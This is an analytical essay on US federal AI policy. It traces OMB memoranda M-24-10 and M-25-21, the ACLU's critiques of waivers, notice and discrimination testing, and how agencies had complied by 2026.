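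Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a score since 2012 to help decide whether to detain people while it tries to deport them. According to research that the ACLU cites, the tool rated 94.6 per cent of people as a high or medium flight risk and 62.1 per cent as a high or medium risk to public safety. A tool that puts almost everyone in the upper categories does little to separate those who need detention from those who don't, although the figures don't prove the ratings wrong, since nobody knows how many of these people would have fled. The researchers concluded that the tool became a way to impose detention in nearly all cases. M-24-10 presumes that risk assessments for immigration detention affect rights, but only if they use AI. If ICE officials had set the score's points by hand, the agency could have argued that the memorandum did not apply.

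OMB defended its definition of AI by saying it came from the statute that told it to write the memorandum. It also refused to include all automated decision systems, because some don't use AI. The first point is a fair answer to the ACLU's complaint that terms such as "human-like perception" have no clear meaning, since OMB couldn't rewrite the statute. But the exclusion for human-defined rules was in OMB's own notes, and OMB could have removed it.

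### Waivers

An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a minimum practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risks to safety or rights, or "would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to consult other relevant officials, put the decision in writing, base it on a risk assessment of that system, and report it to OMB within 30 days. In the draft, the waiver lasted as long as the agency used the AI, though the officer had to reconsider it if conditions changed significantly.

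The ACLU thought this gave agencies too much freedom. It asked OMB to define both grounds, give examples, and state that the ordinary administrative burden of shutting down a harmful system does not count as a reason. It also suggested time limits and review by an oversight board, a civil-rights office or OMB.

OMB did not define either ground for a waiver. Suppose an agency has to pause the software that sorts its disability claims for three months to test it, and 40,000 people would wait longer for a decision. Many people would call that an unacceptable impediment. But the agency might be able to avoid the delay by paying its staff overtime, and neither version of the memorandum explains whether that cost would be enough for a waiver. The extra "undue hardship" ground for waiving the opt-out is close to what the ACLU wanted to exclude.

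OMB did much more on reporting. Under M-24-10, the officer could not delegate the decision to grant a waiver. The agency had to certify every year that each waiver was still valid and publish a summary with its justification, as far as law and government policy allowed. OMB said it made these changes in response to commenters who thought the officers had too much discretion. The ACLU credited the improvement in its March statement.

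Annual certification is weaker than a time limit, because the official who granted a waiver could keep renewing it. Still, journalists and lawyers could now read the reasons for a waiver and object. The ACLU had also wanted agencies to report decisions that a system was not AI, but OMB did not adopt a general rule requiring this. If an agency using the ICE score had decided it was only a set of human rules, the agency would not have needed a waiver, and the new summaries would not have mentioned the score.

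### Notice and explanations

The draft required agencies, where practicable, to tell people when AI "meaningfully influences" a decision about them, but it allowed that notice to come after the decision. The ACLU wanted notice beforehand unless the agency could show that this was impracticable. One of its reasons was that people with disabilities may need accommodations. An applicant who learns only after a rejection that software scored her timed test has lost the chance to ask for more time.

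The ACLU got part of this, because M-24-10's general rule on timely notice applied whether or not the decision went against the person. In a footnote, Young wrote that agencies "should" give notice before the AI takes an action that significantly affects someone, wherever feasible. This advice isn't binding, and the agency judges what is feasible.

OMB strengthened the requirement to notify people after a decision by removing "where practicable", but weakened it by requiring notice only when the use of AI "results in" an adverse decision. An agency could more easily argue that it owed no notice because a score had merely influenced an official. OMB also dropped the draft's advice that these notices be timely and follow the federal plain-writing law. The ACLU had wanted a short form stating the decision, the reasons and how to challenge it, but OMB replied that agencies make too many kinds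 of decisions for one standard notice to work. OMB also added "where practicable" to the right to a human review.

OMB's draft memorandum "strongly encouraged" agencies to explain decisions that AI had influenced, but the ACLU wanted explanations to be mandatory. It relied on *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case in which the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits. The Court also said the person deciding should state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. The ACLU argued that due process should require no less when the government uses AI.

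M-24-10 requires agencies to obey "any existing obligations to provide explanations" but creates no new duty to provide them. OMB said that its practices added to existing law and did not replace it, so a person with a constitutional right to an explanation still had that right.

*Goldberg* strongly supports an explanation for someone losing welfare or Medicaid, but it doesn't show that the Constitution requires one for every use of rights-impacting AI. An unsuccessful job applicant, for example, usually has no comparable claim to the job. The ACLU could still have asked for a general rule as good policy. The Idaho case supports such a rule, because people there had due-process rights but still needed a lawsuit to learn how the spreadsheet worked. A clear duty to explain might have spared them some of that trouble, though M-24-10 could have imposed one only on federal agencies.

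OMB pointed out in both versions that it may be technically impossible to explain fully how a complex model reached its result. It suggested that agencies could instead describe the data, the system's design and its role in the decision. For a simple tool like PATTERN, an agency could disclose much more, including the points for each answer.

### Consultation and unprotected groups

The draft told agencies to consult affected groups "to the extent practicable" and to consider not using the AI if the feedback was negative. The ACLU wanted the consultation to be "meaningful, not just pro forma", and wanted each agency to publish the feedback it received and what it did in response.

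The ACLU's evidence came from a 2019 paper by Anna Brown and colleagues on workshops about a child welfare risk score that was already in use. Only 18 of the 95 participants came from families that the authorities had investigated. The rest worked for or with the child welfare agency. Participants worried about bias and about families having no way to dispute a score. The ACLU complained that the researchers mostly recommended better messaging. One suggestion was to rework the model into a mathematically equivalent form that people might see differently.

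OMB removed "to the extent practicable" and added that agencies had to ask for views on how they carried out the minimum practices, including the opt-out. But it dropped the duty to consider abandoning a system after negative feedback, and it did not require agencies to publish the feedback or their response. An agency could therefore still hold a consultation like the one in the 2019 paper, as long as it did so earlier.

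The ACLU's last request was about historically marginalized groups that federal discrimination law doesn't protect, such as people with little education, a criminal record or an unusual source of income. It asked agencies to check for effects on these groups and reduce any that weren't relevant to the system's purpose. That condition matters because a tool such as PATTERN could hardly avoid using criminal history.

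OMB did not adopt this as a rule. But the duty to reduce disparities that "decrease equity" was not limited to protected classes, and Biden's February 2023 order defined equity to include people affected by persistent poverty. An agency could have used that language to protect some of the people the ACLU had in mind.

### Commenters who wanted less

OMB received 208 written comments, and many argued, contrary to the ACLU, that the memorandum was too strict. Some commenters thought the definitions would cover harmless uses of AI, and others thought the notice rules would burden agencies too much. Some objected that nobody could exhaustively document hundreds of gigabytes of training data, and that vendors might have to reveal trade secrets. OMB accepted descriptive summaries of the data but kept the documentation requirement because flawed training data can make a system perform badly.

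Others wanted OMB to go further than the ACLU had asked. They proposed banning predictive policing and emotion recognition, or making agencies' budgets depend on compliance. OMB refused both. It relied on agencies to weigh each system's benefits against its risks instead of imposing bans.

The objection about the burden on agencies has some merit. An agency with two or three data scientists can't examine everything closely, and documenting harmless programs leaves them less time to test dangerous ones. The ACLU accepted this to some degree. It warned that reporting every decision about whether a system counted as AI could overburden agencies and OMB, and asked OMB to work out when such reports were worth having.

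## Which safeguards survived the change of administration?

The Trump administration kept most of the rules on testing, impact assessments and human review. It dropped the general right to opt out, the duty to tell people when AI led to a decision against them, and the separate check for discrimination.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which contained over 100 requirements for agencies by GAO's count, but M-24-10 stayed in force. The revocation cancelled the order but did not address what agencies had already done under it, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) explains. OMB had also based the memorandum partly on two statutes, which a president can't repeal. Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January, directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit a policy of strengthening America's "global AI dominance", according to Akin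 Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the old memorandum's minimum practices, so those practices were binding for only about four months.

### Akselrod and Venzke's case for the Biden measures

Akselrod and Venzke published their article on 11 February, while M-24-10 was still in force. They called the Biden measures "modest" and basic, and argued that the measures save money. Regular testing shows whether a tool obeys civil-rights law, works accurately and is worth what the agency spends on it. They wrote that governments without proper guardrails had often ended up with costly and inaccurate systems. They named none, though the ACLU had a good example in Idaho's Medicaid spreadsheet.

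Akselrod and Venzke also warned that faster adoption would add to harms that were already happening. For example, if a tool wrongly flags 2 per cent of benefit claims as fraudulent, an agency that goes from checking 10,000 claims a year with it to checking 200,000 will wrongly flag 4,000 instead of 200, even though the tool is no worse. Their reasoning is sound, but the warning was a forecast, and they gave no figures.

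Akselrod and the ACLU were particularly worried about federal hiring. They feared that a new executive order directing agencies to "integrate modern technology" into hiring meant using automated video interviews, game-like tests and chatbots.

The ACLU had spent much of the previous two years criticizing the same measures as too weak, but an organization can find a rule inadequate and still prefer it to no rule. Akselrod and Venzke didn't pretend that the rules had been strong. But they were too pessimistic when they wrote that Trump was "set to completely roll back" Biden's protections. Two months later, M-25-21 kept many of the protections that applied to agencies' own use of AI.

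### The letter of March 2025

On 6 March the ACLU and 12 other organizations asked Russell Vought, OMB's new director, to keep the inventories and the minimum practices, arguing that federal law mandates both (ACLU, 2025). The letter lists Venzke as the contact and doesn't mention Akselrod.

They were right about the inventories. The Advancing American AI Act requires each agency to prepare and maintain one, so OMB could not simply have abolished them. The claim is weaker for the minimum practices. The AI in Government Act of 2020 told OMB to identify "best practices" for finding and reducing discriminatory effects, and GAO had recommended that OMB issue guidance that does so. But OMB could probably have satisfied that part of the 2020 Act with a list of recommendations, without requiring agencies to follow them or to stop using a tool that fails.

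The coalition also tried to persuade Vought that much of M-24-10 was Trump's own policy. Trump's December 2020 order had told agencies to look for uses of AI whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks", which is at least as strict as M-24-10's "meaningfully outweigh". That order also created the first inventories, and it was still in force. The letter was less convincing when it relied on OMB's 2020 guidance about discrimination and disclosure, because that guidance was about regulating AI outside the government. In 2023 the ACLU had wanted OMB to revise that guidance.

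In trying to save M-24-10, the coalition made the memorandum sound stronger than it was. Its members called it "a functional, effective compromise" in their letter, although a year earlier the ACLU had said that exceptions and waivers "significantly undercut" it. They also wrote that notice of an adverse decision "must be timely", but Young had only told agencies to consider the timing.

### What M-25-21 kept and dropped

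Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI. The main rules compare as follows:

| Safeguard | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety | Much the same test |
| Impact assessment | Required, with a test of benefits against risks | Required, with a cost analysis and a signature accepting the risk |
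| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Review during use | At least yearly, with new tests | Periodic, where feasible |
| Discrimination | Compare groups, reduce disparities, stop if the risk of unlawful discrimination remains | No separate check |
| Notice | When people deal with the AI, and after adverse decisions | No individual notice, but a public inventory |
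| Appeal to a human | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Opt-out | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Waivers | By the Chief AI Officer, with a public summary | Same |
| Exemptions | National security systems and intelligence agencies | Same, plus pilots |

OMB still presumes that facial recognition by law enforcement, immigration risk assessments, benefits decisions and pre-employment screening are high-impact. The new list leaves out emotion detection, surveillance of children in school and child custody recommendations, which the coalition had cited as examples of what M-24-10 covered. These uses still count as high-impact if they meet the general definition.

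Agencies can also rebut the presumption more easily. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could do this, after a risk assessment. Under M-25-21, an "appropriate agency official" can do it by sending the Chief AI Officer written documentation. The Chief AI Officer can overrule that official, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision.

M-25-21's rules on impact assessments no longer tell agencies to reject a system whose benefits don't meaningfully outweigh its risks. An independent reviewer inside the agency comments on the assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk. The signature is an improvement because it makes one person answerable for the decision, but that person can approve a system the old rule would have rejected. Vought kept a rule that agencies must stop using high-impact AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible".

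The loss of the discrimination check matters more. If an agency used the résumé tool that missed far more of the qualified women than of the qualified men, M-25-21 would require it to describe any data about protected classes, document possible effects on civil rights, and plan how to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination. The memorandum doesn't expressly require the agency to compare the tool's results for men and women. A careless agency could therefore write a page of general assurances, though a careful one would make the comparison anyway, since it can hardly document the effects on civil rights without looking at them.

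On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and rules against disparate impact. The order couldn't repeal Title VII and didn't amend M-25-21. But the tool's effect on women is a disparate impact, so the order may make officials more reluctant to measure it.

M-25-21 keeps the chance to appeal, but the loss of notice makes an appeal less likely. A woman whose résumé the tool ranks too low may never learn that the agency used software, so she has no reason to ask for a human review. She can't avoid the tool in advance either, unless it is part of a pilot that lets her opt out. A pilot is otherwise exempt from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies it, the agency applies the practices where practicable, and the pilot is "of limited scale and duration", a phrase Vought didn't define.

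The waiver rules hardly changed. Brookings describes the publication of waivers as new, but Young had already required it.

### The administration's reasons and the reactions

In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing. Vought likewise told agencies to remove "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and keep safeguards proportionate to risk. The concern is reasonable, and some commenters had raised it in 2023, but neither man offered figures on how much delay the minimum practices had caused. Preparing for those practices since March 2024 had put some burden on agencies, but it can't explain much of a gap that had built up over years.

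The ACLU reacted fairly favorably, welcoming the survival of "several critical safeguards", including testing, monitoring, appeals and human oversight. Venzke said the guidance recognized that AI must use taxpayers' resources efficiently and "work for the American people", which was close to the argument he and Akselrod had made in February. The ACLU's statement doesn't quote Akselrod. It also said OMB had removed key protections for transparency and civil-rights enforcement, but the only one it named was notice of adverse decisions. It didn't mention the opt-out or the comparison between groups.

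The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which had signed the March letter, was much more critical. In *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, Wildgen acknowledged that the memorandum was strong in some areas but objected that it omitted explicit language on civil-rights enforcement and transparency. She connected this to reports that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was using AI to choose which programs and staff to cut. Those reports are a reason to want strong rules, but they aren't evidence about the text of M-25-21. The two organizations mostly agreed about the text. The ACLU put more weight on what OMB had kept, perhaps because it had expected to lose more, but its statement made the change to discrimination testing look smaller than it was.

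The ACLU's approval didn't extend to the administration's wider policy. In July 2025 the ACLU called Trump's AI Action Plan "a dangerous step backward" for civil rights, partly because of the plan's approach to state AI laws.

### What agencies had done by late 2026

M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the new minimum practices or stop using the AI. An agency that had missed M-24-10's deadline therefore got another 16 months.

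FedScoop contacted 28 agencies that April for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 high-impact systems in use, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact systems. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security (DHS), had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied. DHS was the most worrying of these because its agents were using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs.

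FedScoop relied on inventories and agencies' own statements, so a completed inventory field shows that an agency reports having done the work, but little about how well it did that work. Auditors at GAO found that, as of January 2026, OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. Because that finding is about the guidance, it doesn't show how many agencies skipped an assessment.

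Waivers were rare. The Energy Department waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it classed the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver. The low number of waivers is only partly reassuring, because agencies could more easily avoid the minimum practices by reclassifying a use as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But reclassification removes all the minimum practices, whereas a waiver removes only the ones it lists, and the Chief AI Officer has to recertify it every year.

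In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, explained how agencies could take this route in hiring. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, urged them to adopt AI, citing the hiring order that had worried Akselrod and Venzke. He accepted that OMB presumes résumé screening to be high-impact, but said the software's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the application and uses it to justify the decision. He took the same view of software that scores and ranks applicants, as long as an official can trace each score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers. If officials merely approve the software's output, the agency must treat the software as high-impact.

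This is a defensible reading of "principal basis", and Kupor was clear that a nominal review is not enough. But if a recruiter spends five minutes on each of 2,000 applications, the independent review takes about 167 hours, much of the time the agency hoped to save. Busy recruiters will be tempted to approve the tool's ranking. If the agency has already recorded that recruiters review every application, M-25-21 no longer requires the testing that might reveal how many qualified women the tool misses. Kupor's list of five things agencies must still check includes veterans' preference and access for disabled applicants, but not a comparison of results for men and women. Existing rules on validating hiring methods still apply.

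Agencies may also lack the staff for real reviews. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, attributed the title's claim to one Agriculture Department IT official. The claim wasn't specifically about hiring, but Kupor's approach depends on having enough people to do the reading.

DHS gave its Chief AI Officer still more discretion. Its new directive, which took effect in September 2026, keeps a ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. But according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, the officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told her. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so if DHS waives one of M-25-21's minimum practices, it has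 to publish a summary as far as the law allows. But the surveillance ban is DHS's own rule, so M-25-21 doesn't require DHS to publish a waiver of it. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded that the department and its immigration enforcement agency had not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

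In the ACLU's *Your Questions Answered* (2026), published on 16 January, before the compliance deadline, Akselrod said that agencies were using AI and other automated systems to decide who gets benefits and what they receive. She said that "AI should be held to strict standards when dealing with people's lives". She didn't mention M-25-21 or any particular agency, but she complained that organizations often use AI to make decisions about people without clearly disclosing it. M-25-21 leaves that problem largely unsolved. If a federal agency uses AI to cut someone's benefits, the memorandum gives that person a chance to appeal, when appropriate, but doesn't require the agency to tell them that it used AI.
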